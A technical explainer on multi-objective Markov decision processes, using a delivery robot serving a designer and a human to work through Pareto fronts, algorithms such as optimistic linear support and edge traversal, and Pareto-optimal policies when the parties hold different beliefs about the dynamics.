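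The probability α differs from b when one policy visits the state more often. Suppose the wide way took one extra step, so that a round trip lasted two steps by the short way and three by the wide way. The robot would spend 1/2 of its time in the room state under fast-short and 1/3 under fast-wide. To divide its time equally between the two kinds of trip, it should go short with probability

α = (0.5 × 1/2) / (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.6.

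Out of 100 deliveries, the 60 short trips and the 40 wide trips would then take 120 steps each.

Luo and Pappas state their one-state result without the words "almost surely" because their proof concerns neighbours in the polytope of occupancy measures. Neighbours on the front can still differ in several states when ties occur in those states at once. But the path of single-state changes covers the edge between them, so with two reward functions the robot never needs to randomise in more than one state to achieve a point on the front.

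Mixing policies that are not neighbours can produce a dominated policy. If the delivery robot tossed a coin in the hall and another in the room, it would be mixing fast-short with polite-wide. Its returns would be (19.185, 2.75), which is worse for both parties than fast-wide. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues show that a program that learns by copying two Pareto-optimal experts can also learn a dominated policy if it pools their demonstrations, even from unlimited data.

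### What a ban on randomising changes

Engineers may have good reasons to forbid randomisation. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, point out that randomisation makes behaviour harder to reproduce and debug, and that manufacturers want every copy of a product to have the same design. Without randomisation, the front loses the points between its corners. A ban can also add policies to the Pareto set, because some policies are dominated only by randomised ones.

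A deterministic policy is supported if it maximises some weighted sum with both weights positive. It is unsupported if no deterministic policy dominates it but no such weighted sum makes it optimal. The starting states can decide which of the two a policy is:

| Policy | Returns from the hall | Status | Returns with half the starts in the room | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast-short | (20, 0) | supported | (15, 0) | supported |
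| polite-short | (19, 1) | dominated | (14.5, 0.5) | unsupported |
| fast-wide | (19.37, 4.5) | supported | (14.335, 4.75) | supported |
| polite-wide | (18.37, 5.5) | supported | (13.835, 5.25) | supported |

Allowing randomised policies removes polite-short from the Pareto set even when half the deliveries start in the room. A robot that drives fast in the hall and goes wide in the room with probability 50% gets an even mixture of fast-short and fast-wide. This earns about (14.67, 2.38), which is better for both parties than polite-short. The same is true for any probability of going wide between about 11% and 75%.

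No weighted sum selects polite-short, because matching fast-short and matching polite-wide require incompatible weights. Polite-short gives the human 0.5 more than fast-short does and the designer 0.5 less, so it scores at least as high only if the human's weight is at least as large as the designer's. It scores at least as high as polite-wide only if the human's weight is at most 0.14 times the designer's.

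If the robot may randomise, the achievable returns form a convex polygon, and every Pareto-optimal point of the polygon maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. Unsupported policies therefore drop out of the Pareto set. Li and colleagues state that Pareto optimality is equivalent to maximising such a sum for any set of returns. This is false for the four deterministic policies, because polite-short is Pareto-optimal among them but maximises no such sum. The equivalence is correct for polytopes, which their main results concern.

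Banning randomisation can leave the human much worse off. Suppose the designer insists on a return of at least 14.4. The only deterministic policies that qualify are fast-short and polite-short, and the better of the two gives the human 0.5. A robot that could randomise would go wide about 90% of the time and give the human about 4.29.

Memory can sometimes replace randomisation. Suppose the robot always drives fast in the hall, then goes short if it came from the hall and wide if it started in the room. This deterministic policy earns (14.65, 2.5) and dominates polite-short. Polite-short is therefore Pareto-optimal only if the robot may neither randomise nor use its history.

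Delgrange and colleagues give a similar example in which the two returns are the chances of reaching two different goals. The deterministic stationary policies achieve only (0.7, 0.7), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A deterministic policy that acts differently on its first visit to one state achieves (1, 0.8). However, they note that when memory has to substitute for randomisation, the best policies may need an arbitrarily large amount of it.

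### How large the set can grow

If the robot may randomise and the front has more than one point, the Pareto set is infinite, but the corners of the front are enough to describe all the returns on it. The number of deterministic policies is the product of the number of actions available in each state, so n states with two actions each give 2ⁿ policies.

Every deterministic policy can be Pareto-optimal. Suppose a robot passes through n rooms in a row and chooses whether to be polite in each. Politeness in the k-th room transfers 2ᵏ units of discounted reward from the designer to the human. The two returns always add up to the same total, so no policy dominates another. With 20 rooms, there are 1,048,576 deterministic policies, each with a different pair of returns. The Pareto front is still a single line segment, and its two endpoints are the returns from never being polite and from always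 being polite.

The number of corners can also grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, construct problems with n states and two objectives whose fronts have at least n^(c log n) corners, for some constant c > 0. This bound grows more slowly than 2ⁿ. They adapted the construction from a shortest-path problem in which every road has two costs. Their objectives are the probabilities of reaching two goals, but the result carries over to discounted returns, because larger rewards at later steps can offset the discount.

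No algorithm can list every corner of such a front in polynomial time, because the list is too long. Etessami and colleagues define an approximate front as a set of achievable points such that, for every achievable point, some member of the set, multiplied by 1 + ε, is at least as good on every objective. They show how to compute such a set in time polynomial in the problem size and in 1/ε. Chatterjee and colleagues had already proved that the front of a discounted problem can be approximated in polynomial time.

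The results for long-run average rewards are similar. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) gives a polynomial-time test for whether a point lies on the front and an exponential-time method for describing the whole front exactly. Approximating the front takes time exponential only in the number of reward functions, which is two here.

### The difficulty of the deterministic-only problem

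Banning randomisation makes the computation harder. Chatterjee and colleagues show that deciding whether some policy achieves a given set of returns takes polynomial time, but the problem becomes NP-complete if the policy must be deterministic and stationary. A proposed policy is easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one.

Delgrange and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even with two objectives. Their proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For the list 3, 5 and 9, whose total is 17, the process moves from the start to one of three states, with probabilities 3/17, 5/17 and 9/17. In each state, one action leads to the first goal and the other to the second.

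A deterministic policy assigns each state to one goal, so its probability of reaching the first goal is a sum of some of the listed numbers, divided by 17. If we require a probability of at least 8/17 for the first goal and at least 9/17 for the second, the policy must match both exactly because they add up to 1. A deterministic policy can do this, since 3 + 5 = 8. If we instead require 10/17 and 7/17, no deterministic policy works, because no selection of the listed numbers adds up to 10. A randomised policy can meet this requirement by choosing the first goal with probability 10/17 in every state.

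This proof relies on numbers with many digits, because subset-sum problems with small numbers are easy to solve. NP-completeness also describes only the worst case, and typical problems may be easier. Delgrange and colleagues computed approximate fronts for deterministic stationary policies on 13 benchmark problems, some with tens of thousands of states. Many of these problems had more than 10^10,000 such policies, too many to check one by one. Their method assigns a 0-or-1 variable to each action in each state and passes the resulting equations to a general-purpose optimiser.

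## Finding the whole set when the dynamics are agreed

An engineer who has a model of the robot's task can use standard software to find the best policy for one reward function. Finding every Pareto-optimal policy takes more work, and the right method depends mainly on whether the robot may randomise. A method that returns only the corners of the front is enough if the robot may randomise, but can miss other Pareto-optimal policies if it may not.

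### A grid of weights

The simplest method turns the two reward functions into one weighted sum and solves the resulting MDP for each weight on a list. Let h be the human's weight and 1 − h the designer's. For each value of h, the program

1. gives every action the single reward (1 − h) × designer's reward + h × human's reward;
2. finds an optimal policy for that reward;
3. computes the policy's returns under the two original reward functions and stores the pair.

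When the designer's weight stayed at 1, the delivery robot's actions tied at human weights of 0.14 and 1. If the two weights must add up to 1, the same ties occur at human weights of about 0.123 and 0.5. Fast-short is optimal below 0.123, fast-wide from there to 0.5, and polite-wide above 0.5. A grid of human weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 finds all three corners in 11 solves.

The grid succeeds because each corner is optimal over a fairly wide range of weights. Suppose the human's rewards were all 100 times larger, which changes the units but not the preferences. Fast-wide would then be optimal only for weights between about 0.0014 and 0.0099. A grid with steps of 0.01 would take 101 solves and still miss it, finding fast-short at 0 and polite-wide at every other weight, and nothing in the output would show that a policy was missing. Li and colleagues list this sensitivity to scale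 among the drawbacks of searching by weights.

A finer grid lowers the risk, but each extra weight requires solving the problem again. Roijers and colleagues describe how robots that learn by trial and error can avoid some of this work by starting each run from the policy learned for the most similar earlier weight.

No grid, however fine, returns an unsupported policy. In *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, Barrett and Narayanan (2008) imagine a guinea pig that can reach one of four stashes of food in a maze, with hay and carrot in the amounts (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). The (0.7, 0.4) stash is never the best choice, whatever the animal's relative taste for hay and carrot. Barrett and Narayanan call that stash dominated, although no other single stash offers at least as much of both foods. A mixture offers more of both, since going to the (1, 0) stash 30%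 of the time and to the (0.6, 0.6) stash otherwise gives (0.72, 0.42) on average.

### Computing each weight from two known corners

There are infinitely many weights, and in 2014 Roijers and colleagues wrote that covering them all with finitely many solves would be a nontrivial result. A method called optimistic linear support achieves it by using the corners already found to compute the next weight. With two reward functions, it works as follows:

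1. Solve for the designer's reward alone and for the human's reward alone. This gives the two ends of the front.
2. Take two neighbouring corners from the list, (D₁, H₁) and (D₂, H₂), where the designer prefers the first and the human the second. Compute the weight at which they have the same score:

   h = (D₁ − D₂) / ((D₁ − D₂) + (H₂ − H₁)).

3. Solve the MDP at that weight. If the best policy scores higher than the two corners, put it on the list between them, which creates two new pairs to test. Otherwise, the line between the two corners is an edge of the front.
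4. Stop when no untested pair remains.

In the delivery example, the ends are (20, 0) and (18.37, 5.5), and they tie at h = 1.63 / (1.63 + 5.5), or about 0.229. Both score 15.43 there. The weighted rewards at this weight are 7.71 for short and 8.32 for wide in the room, and 8.49 for fast and 7.94 for polite in the hall. The optimal policy is therefore fast-wide, which scores 15.97. Two pairs remain to be tested, fast-wide with each end:

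| Human's weight | Best score already known | Best score possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 | fast-short (20, 0) |
| 1 | none | 5.5 | polite-wide (18.37, 5.5) |
| 0.229 | 15.43 | 15.97 | fast-wide (19.37, 4.5) |
| 0.5 | 11.94 | 11.94 | nothing new |
| 0.123 | 17.54 | 17.54 | nothing new |

These five solves prove that the front has no other corner. Each policy's score, plotted against h, is a straight line. The best known score is the highest of the known lines, so its graph is made of straight pieces that meet at the tie weights. The best possible score is the highest of all the lines, so its graph is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. Over each straight piece, the gap between the two graphs is therefore also convex and is largest at one end, so if there is no gap at the tie weights, there is none between them. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement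 Learning* (2024) cites Roijers for the general theorem that the largest possible improvement always occurs at some tie weight, or "corner weight".

Every solve either finds a corner or confirms an edge, so a front with N corners takes 2N − 1 solves. If a test weight matches the slope of an edge, the solver may return a policy partway along that edge, which adds a harmless point to the list and perhaps an extra solve or two. With more than two reward functions the count is less simple, but *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that a close variant also stops. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, and so finitely many corner weights, and the program never tests the same one twice. On the Deep Sea Treasure problem, a run in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*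 (2022) found the complete set in 13 iterations.

The method is called "optimistic" because it first tests the weight with the largest possible gain. Once the two ends are known, no policy can give the designer more than 20 or the human more than 5.5. At a weight of 0.229, no score can therefore exceed 16.69, so the gain is at most 1.26. After the program finds fast-wide, similar bounds limit the gain to 0.35 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.29 at 0.123, so it tests 0.5 first. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses the same kind of ranking to choose weights for a program that reconfigures an electricity network. An engineer who stopped after three solves would know that no missing policy could improve any weighted score by more than 0.35.

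The proof of completeness requires exact solves. Fast-wide improved the score at its weight by only 0.54, so a solver with a larger error might have missed it and left a false edge between the two ends. Like the grid, the method finds only supported policies, but it is insensitive to units because it computes its weights from the returns. If the human's rewards were 100 times larger, it would still take five solves.

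### Breaking ties at the ends

Only the two end solves, where one party's weight is zero, can return a policy that is weakly but not strongly Pareto-optimal, because that party's losses don't affect the weighted score. When both weights are positive, any policy that dominated the returned one would have a higher weighted score, so the returned policy must be strongly Pareto-optimal.

An engineer can break ties at the designer's end in two stages:

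1. Solve for the designer's reward and keep, in each state, only the actions that achieve the highest designer's value.
2. Solve the reduced MDP for the human's reward.

In the tied version of the example, where the wide way is also worth 10 to the designer, both actions in the room survive the first stage, and the second stage chooses wide. At the human's end, the parties swap roles. In the original example, each state keeps only one action, so the second stage has nothing left to choose. Because computers round numbers, the program should treat actions as tied when their values differ by less than the solver's error.

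Replacing the zero with a small positive weight looks simpler, but how small the weight must be depends on the problem. In the original example, a human weight of 0.13 already selects fast-wide, so the search would miss fast-short.

### Dynamic programming with sets of values

Methods that use weighted sums cannot find unsupported policies. In 1982 the mathematician Douglas White proposed a method without weights. Ordinary dynamic programming stores one number for each state, the best value found so far, and updates it from the numbers stored for the states that can come next. White's method stores a set of value pairs for each state. To update a state, the program

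1. takes each action in turn and picks one stored pair from every state the action might lead to, in every possible combination;
2. averages each combination using the transition probabilities, discounts it, and adds the action's two rewards;
3. pools the results for all actions and deletes the dominated pairs.

For the delivery robot, the room's set is (10, 0) and (9.3, 5). In the hall, driving fast turns these into (20, 0) and (19.37, 4.5), and driving politely turns them into (19, 1) and (18.37, 5.5). The program deletes (19, 1) and finds the whole front in two updates, without solving any weighted problem.

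The sets grow quickly when actions have random outcomes. If an action can lead to three states and each stores 10 pairs, that action alone has 1,000 combinations. Policies that change their action over time enlarge the sets further. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White with one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action gives a discounted total of (10, 10), while alternating between the other two gives about (15.8, 14.2). The program therefore has to keep such changing policies, and there is no limit to how many of them can be undominated.

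Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020), in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, show that the Pareto front stays manageable only in narrow cases. Suppose the problem is deterministic, a run lasts at most d steps, there is no discount, and all rewards are whole numbers within a range of width R. With two reward functions, the front then has at most Rd + 1 points. If any one of these conditions fails, the number can grow exponentially or become infinite. For example, suppose a robot has one state, a discount of 0.5 and two actions that give rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). After n updates, its set contains 2ⁿ pairs, none of which dominates another. A corner search on the same problem needs only three solves. Two find (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the third confirms that no point lies beyond the line between them.

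Mandow and colleagues also measured this growth. They used a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which the submarine moves right or down and, where both moves are possible, goes the wrong way 20% of the time. The full grid has 11 rows and 10 columns, and they solved it for the leftmost column, then the leftmost two, and so on. They compared the exact sets with those from a program that rounds values to a precision of 0.02 after each update:

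| Columns | Pairs in the exact set | Pairs with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 56 | 34 |
| 5 | 3,542 | 107 |
| 6 | 34,243 | 143 |
| 7 | over 96 hours | 344 |
| 10 | over 96 hours | 491 |

Rounding lost little accuracy where the exact front was available for comparison. With six columns, the areas under the rounded and exact fronts agreed to one decimal place. A second problem, in which the robot could revisit cells, was harder even with rounding. On a five-by-five grid, the program finished within the 12-hour limit only when it rounded to whole numbers.

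White's method also has an error in its theory, which went unnoticed for four decades. White claimed that the sets contain exactly the undominated values of policies that depend only on the current state and time. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension of the Bellman Equations*, gives a problem with two states, two actions, three decisions and 64 such policies. Their returns include six undominated pairs. White's equations produce those six pairs plus seven that none of the 64 policies achieves.

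The extra pairs come from how the program combines values. Suppose an action leads by chance to state A or state B, and both lead on to C. The program may combine a pair for A that assumes one action in C with a pair for B that assumes another. A robot can follow that plan only if it remembers whether it came through A or B. Mifrani proves that White's equations are correct for policies that remember the states visited. They are also correct for policies without memory if the dynamics are deterministic, as in the delivery example, or if there are at most two decisions. Some of the 34,243 pairs for the submarine may therefore be achievable only if it remembers its path.

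This makes the method less useful to an engineer who has banned randomising. It returns unsupported policies, but it can also return policies that need memory, and these can displace the policies the engineer wanted. For example, when half of the delivery robot's runs start in the room, a policy that remembers the starting state displaces polite-short. An engineer who forbids both randomising and memory needs a different method, such as the 0-or-1 formulation of Delgrange and colleagues. For small problems where memory is acceptable, r-universe's *Solution Methods for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is a ready-made package that includes vector-valued dynamic programming.

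Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration performs the same kind of update but keeps smaller sets, storing only the pairs that are best for some weight, which are the corners of a convex hull. With two reward functions, combining two hulls of 10 corners each gives at most 20 corners, whereas White's method might have to keep 100 pairs. The method also avoids conflicting plans because, for any one weight, the best way to continue from C is the same however the robot got there.

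The output is the same set of corners that a corner search finds, but for every state at once, which helps when the starting state is uncertain. Barrett and Narayanan allow negative weights unless the engineer rules them out. With negative weights, the program would keep polite-short, a corner of the delivery robot's polygon on the side that is bad for both parties. Restricting the weights to positive values removes it and reduces the computation, which still depends on the number of corners. Barrett and Narayanan allow that, in the worst case, every deterministic policy could be optimal for some weight.

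Both methods need a model of the dynamics. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) introduced Pareto Q-learning, which lets a robot learn the sets from experience. Ordinary Q-learning moves an old estimate slightly towards each new observation. To do this with sets, the program would have to match each old pair to a new one, but pairs appear and disappear as the estimates change. Pareto Q-learning avoids this matching by storing, for each action in each state, the average immediate reward separately from the set of undominated pairs for what follows. The program adds them only when it needs the total. If the dynamics are uncertain, it also counts how often each next state occurs.

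Pareto Q-learning deletes only dominated pairs, so it can find unsupported policies, but its sets can grow as White's sets do. Van Moffaert and Nowé restrict it to tasks that end. They argue that it converges but don't give a formal proof.

Once a program has stored the sets, the robot still has to follow one policy consistently. Driving fast and driving politely in the hall each lead to some undominated pair, as do going short and going wide in the room. A robot that picked any of these actions in each state could drive politely and then go short, which is the dominated policy. Van Moffaert and Nowé have the robot track a target to prevent this. To earn (19.37, 4.5), the delivery robot drives fast, subtracts the reward of (11, 0), and divides by the discount of 0.9. Its target in the room is then (9.3, 5), which it achieves by going wide.

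### Walking along the edges

Li and colleagues use the fact that neighbouring corners almost always differ in one state. Their algorithm solves a single MDP and then moves from corner to corner:

1. Choose any two positive weights and solve the MDP for the weighted sum. Put the resulting policy in a queue.
2. Take a policy from the queue and evaluate every deterministic policy that differs from it in one state.
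3. Discard any of these neighbours that another neighbour dominates.
4. Draw the convex hull of the remaining neighbours and the current policy. Keep the edges that meet at the current policy and lie on the front, and add any new corners at their far ends to the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

In the delivery example, the walk starts from fast-wide when the human weight is 0.3. Changing the action in the hall gives polite-wide, and changing the action in the room gives fast-short. Neither dominates the other, and both edges from fast-wide lie on the front, so both policies join the queue. Their only other neighbour is polite-short, which fast-wide dominates, so the queue is then empty and the front is complete. The walk took one solve and evaluated all four policies, so it was no less work than checking every policy. It saves work in larger problems, such as one with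 20 states and two actions in each, where there are more than a million deterministic policies but each has only 20 neighbours.

The walk can miss a corner if the robot never starts in some states. To avoid this, an engineer can run the walk with an equal chance of starting in every state, then recompute the returns from the real starting state. This loses no corner, because a policy that is optimal for a weighted sum in every state is optimal from any start. Some policies may earn the same returns from the real start, and the engineer can drop the duplicates. The program must also handle ties. When neighbouring corners differ in several states, it must be able to continue from a policy partway along an edge.

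### Costs and tests

Li and colleagues compare the cost of their algorithm with that of optimistic linear support. Let N be the number of corners, S the number of states, A the number of actions in each state and K the number of reward functions. Up to constant factors, optimistic linear support costs

N²K + N·C(weights) + N·(C(solve) + C(evaluate)),

and edge traversal costs

C(solve) + N·(S(A − 1)·C(evaluate) + C(prune) + C(hull)),

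where each C is the cost of doing the named step once. Li and colleagues conclude that edge traversal is cheaper because solving an MDP costs much more than evaluating one policy.

For two reward functions, the formulas alone don't determine which method needs less computation. The corner search's N² term comes from comparing each new weight with all the earlier ones, which is unnecessary when a new corner replaces one pair of neighbours with two pairs. The search then needs about two solves per corner. Edge traversal needs S(A − 1) evaluations per corner, which is 48 with 8 states and 7 actions, and 9,000 with 1,000 states and 10 actions. If a solver finds an optimal policy in a few dozen evaluations, two solves take much less computation than 9,000 evaluations.

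The published algorithm evaluates every neighbour in full, but most of those evaluations are avoidable. When a policy changes its action in one state, each party's return changes by the immediate effect on that party's value in the state, multiplied by the number of discounted visits the new policy makes there. The number of visits is the same for both parties, so it cancels out of the ratio of the designer's loss to the human's gain. This ratio determines which neighbour comes next, and it depends only on the current policy's values, so a single evaluation of that policy is enough to compare all its neighbours. From fast-short, the designer loses 0.7 and the human gains 5 by going wide, a ratio of 0.14, while driving politely has a ratio of 1 because the loss and the gain are both 1. The walk should therefore change the action in the room first. With this shortcut, edge traversal should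 beat the corner search on large problems with two reward functions.

Li and colleagues tested their edge-traversal algorithm on small problems, including one experiment with 5 and 8 states, 5 to 7 actions and three reward functions. They compared it with a program that listed every undominated deterministic policy and computed the convex hull. Edge traversal found the complete front every time, and its running time stayed manageable while the other program's rose steeply. With A actions and s states there are Aˢ deterministic policies, or about 5.8 million for 7 actions and 8 states. That number grows exponentially only with the number of states, though Li and colleagues describe the rise in running time as exponential in the number of actions.

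Another experiment compared edge traversal with optimistic linear support, using 5 and 8 states and four reward functions. Both methods were quick on the smallest problems, but the running time of optimistic linear support grew much faster as the number of states and actions increased. A designer and one human have only two reward functions between them, which is the case where choosing the next weight is easiest. Neither experiment tested that case, so the results are weak evidence about which method is faster there.

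Robots need far larger models. Suppose an engineer divides an office floor into 50 by 50 squares. A robot with four possible headings, sharing the floor with one person who may stand in any square, has 25 million states, about three million times as many as in the largest test by Li and colleagues. Mandow and colleagues computed exact sets only for grids of at most 66 cells. A corner search can use any MDP solver, but those that can handle large problems are usually approximate, and their errors can lead the search to confirm an edge that does not exist.

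## When the human also has a different model of the dynamics

The achievable returns formed a polygon because the designer and the human computed them from the same occupancy measures. But the two may also disagree about what the robot's actions will do. For example, a person who doesn't know that a vase restricts the robot's arm will expect different results from the same commands than the designer does. Each party then has their own transition probabilities, and perhaps their own discount, so the same policy can have different occupancy measures in the two models. In that case the polygon argument fails, even in a problem with a single state.

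### Go or wait

Suppose a robot at a doorway can either go or wait. The designer and the human both use a discount of 0.9, but they disagree about the rewards and about what waiting does:

| Action | Designer's model | Human's model |
|---|---|---|
| go | pays 1 and ends the task | pays 0 and ends the task |
| wait | pays 0 and changes nothing | pays 1 and ends the task |

If the robot goes with probability q whenever it has the choice, the designer's return D satisfies D = q + 0.9(1 − q)D, so D = q / (0.1 + 0.9q). The human believes that the first action ends the task, so her return is 1 − q.

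| Policy | Designer's return | Human's return |
|---|---|---|
| always go | 1 | 0 |
| always wait | 0 | 1 |
| toss a coin once, then always go or always wait | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| toss a coin at every step | 0.909 | 0.5 |
| wait once, then go | 0.9 | 1 |
| toss a coin at the first step, then go | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Tossing a coin at every step dominates tossing it once. The designer believes waiting only delays the robot, so a robot that keeps tossing will soon go. The human believes the first toss decides the outcome, so she is indifferent between the two policies. This could not happen if the designer and the human agreed on the dynamics, because then no policy's returns would lie outside the polygon.

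Memory helps even more. Waiting once and then going gives the human the same return as always waiting, and gives the designer 0.9 instead of 0. If the robot can use only stationary policies, every value of q is Pareto-optimal, because raising q helps the designer and hurts the human. If it can also remember whether it has waited, the Pareto front is the line segment from (0.9, 1) to (1, 0), and the only stationary policy on it is always going.

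Suppose the designer requires at least 80% of the best possible return. The only deterministic stationary policy that meets this requirement is always going, which gives the human 0. A randomised stationary policy can give her about 0.71, and waiting once and then going gives her 1.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the general result that the combinations of returns achievable with memory still form a convex set when the transition probabilities differ between models. This is because the robot can choose randomly between two policies at the start and remember which one it chose. Stationary policies may miss part of the Pareto front.

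Stationary policies can even miss the entire Pareto front. Grand-Clément's example has two actions, two models and a discount of 0.5. In the first model, the first action is worth 1 and the second leaves the robot where it was. In the second model, the second action is worth 4 and the first leaves the robot where it was. Stationary policies trace a curve from (0, 4) to (1, 0), while the Pareto front for policies with memory runs from (0.5, 4) to (1, 2). The curve lies entirely below that front, so every stationary policy is dominated.

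### Why the linear programme fails

When the designer and the human agree on the dynamics, an engineer can find points on the Pareto front with a linear programme, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the visit counts, and flow constraints keep them consistent with the dynamics. The programme maximises the human's return, while one more constraint keeps the designer's return above a chosen level.

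With two models, the programme needs two lists of counts. Let x be the counts in the designer's model and y the counts in the human's. In the go-or-wait example the flow constraints are

x(go) + 0.1·x(wait) = 1 and y(go) + y(wait) = 1.

The designer's return is x(go) and the human's is y(wait). With only these constraints, the programme would set both returns to 1, by always going in the designer's model and always waiting in the human's. The robot can't do both. A stationary policy has to use the same odds in both models, which requires

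x(go)·y(wait) = x(wait)·y(go).

This condition multiplies unknowns together, so the programme is no longer linear. Hanni and colleagues say that the standard linear programme for constrained MDPs does not solve their problem because the two occupancy measures do not match.

### Weights that follow the evidence

When two parties have the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their rewards, with weights that stay fixed throughout the run. This is a form of the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, derived the corresponding result for parties with different beliefs.

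They assume that the task lasts a fixed number of steps and that the robot remembers everything it has observed. Before it starts, it may also draw lots between policies. The two parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Let h be the history so far, and let D and H stand for the designer and the human. A Pareto-optimal robot then chooses, after every history, an action that maximises

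w_D · P_D(observations | actions) · E_D[designer's total reward | h, action]
+ w_H · P_H(observations | actions) · E_H[human's total reward | h, action].

The weights w_D and w_H are set at the start. P_D and P_H are the probabilities that each party's model gave to the robot's observations, given its actions. E_D and E_H are the rewards each party expects if the robot takes this action and then follows its policy. The robot therefore judges the benefit to each party by that party's beliefs and shifts weight towards the party whose model predicted the observations better.

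The proof combines the two models into one by adding a hidden coin that lands on D with probability w_D and on H with probability w_H. The coin determines which party's model is true and whose reward counts. A policy's expected reward in this combined problem is exactly the weighted sum of the two parties' returns. As the robot makes observations, it updates the odds on the coin by Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability that party's model assigned to the observations. When both models assign the same probabilities, the ratio of the weights never changes, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case.

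In the go-or-wait example, suppose the two weights add up to 1. Waiting first lowers the designer's expected reward by 0.1 and raises the human's by 1, so the robot should wait if the human's weight is above 1/11. If the task then continues, which is impossible under her model, her weight falls to 0 and the robot goes. A robot that reset her weight to 0.6 at every step would wait forever, which is a dominated policy.

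Critch and Russell give the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob after seeing its colour. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

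No robot with fixed weights can give both Alice and Bob an expected 27. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it splits the cake, and above 2/3 it gives Alice the whole cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 it can break ties by colour, but one of them still expects at most 20. Under the theorem, equal starting weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob once the robot sees a red cake, so Alice gets all of it. Any starting weight for Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82 produces the same bet.

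The theorem needs a small correction because it allows a weight of 0, which can select a policy that is only weakly Pareto-optimal, such as always waiting. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, uses the weak definition of Pareto optimality, under which the theorem is correct.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule on a small grid with two goals. The first party wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. The second party wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of failing. When moves in fact always succeeded, the robot first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. Eight successes multiply the odds in favour of the first party by (1/0.8)⁸, or about six.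 When moves could fail, the first move failed, so the first party's weight dropped to 0 and the robot went to goal 2.

Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party would expect at each point by running 100 simulations from there in that party's own model. In the first run, the second party expected a good outcome until the robot turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. In the second run, the first party could tell after one move that the robot would never reach goal 1. They point out that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

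Oddly, in the napkin example, the rule would reduce the weight on the person's wishes each time she failed to predict an arm movement, even though she wasn't wrong to want the napkin within reach. If the designer's dynamics are the true ones, as Hanni and colleagues assume, the human's weight can't rise on average, and it will tend towards 0 if the robot keeps making observations that distinguish the two models.

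### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to an even split, but whatever the true chance of a red cake is, at least one of them is making a mistake. If that chance is p, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob. An even split is worth 20 to each, so the bet is better for Alice only if p is above 2/3, and for Bob only if p is below 1/3.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015; written in 1997) describes a poor country that may get a bridge to a richer neighbour. Everyone in the country wants the bridge, but for incompatible reasons. Some expect it to sweep away their old way of life and want that to happen. The others expect only a little extra traffic and want the old way of life to survive.

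Mongin argues that such agreement gives an outside observer no reason to build the bridge. A preference isn't a reason in itself, so the observer has to look at the reasons behind it, and these conflict. The observer doesn't have to reject the bridge either. Spurious agreement is also common. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, if two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, they agree spuriously on infinitely many choices.

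All the dominance in the go-or-wait example is of this kind. Suppose both parties came to share one belief about how likely a wait is to end the task. If that chance is e, and each party keeps their own rewards, every policy's returns satisfy

designer's return + (0.1 + 0.9e) × human's return = 1.

For every value of e from 0 to 1, the returns then lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, so no policy dominates another. The designer and the human can both rule out a policy only because they disagree about waiting.

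The human can also lose a lot from the agreement. She values always waiting and waiting once equally because she expects the first wait to end the task. If the designer is right that waiting changes nothing, always waiting would give her a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 10, while waiting once and then going would give her a total of 1. A robot that replaced the "dominated" policy of always waiting with waiting once and then going would cut her true return by 90%, and given her beliefs, she would have no objection.

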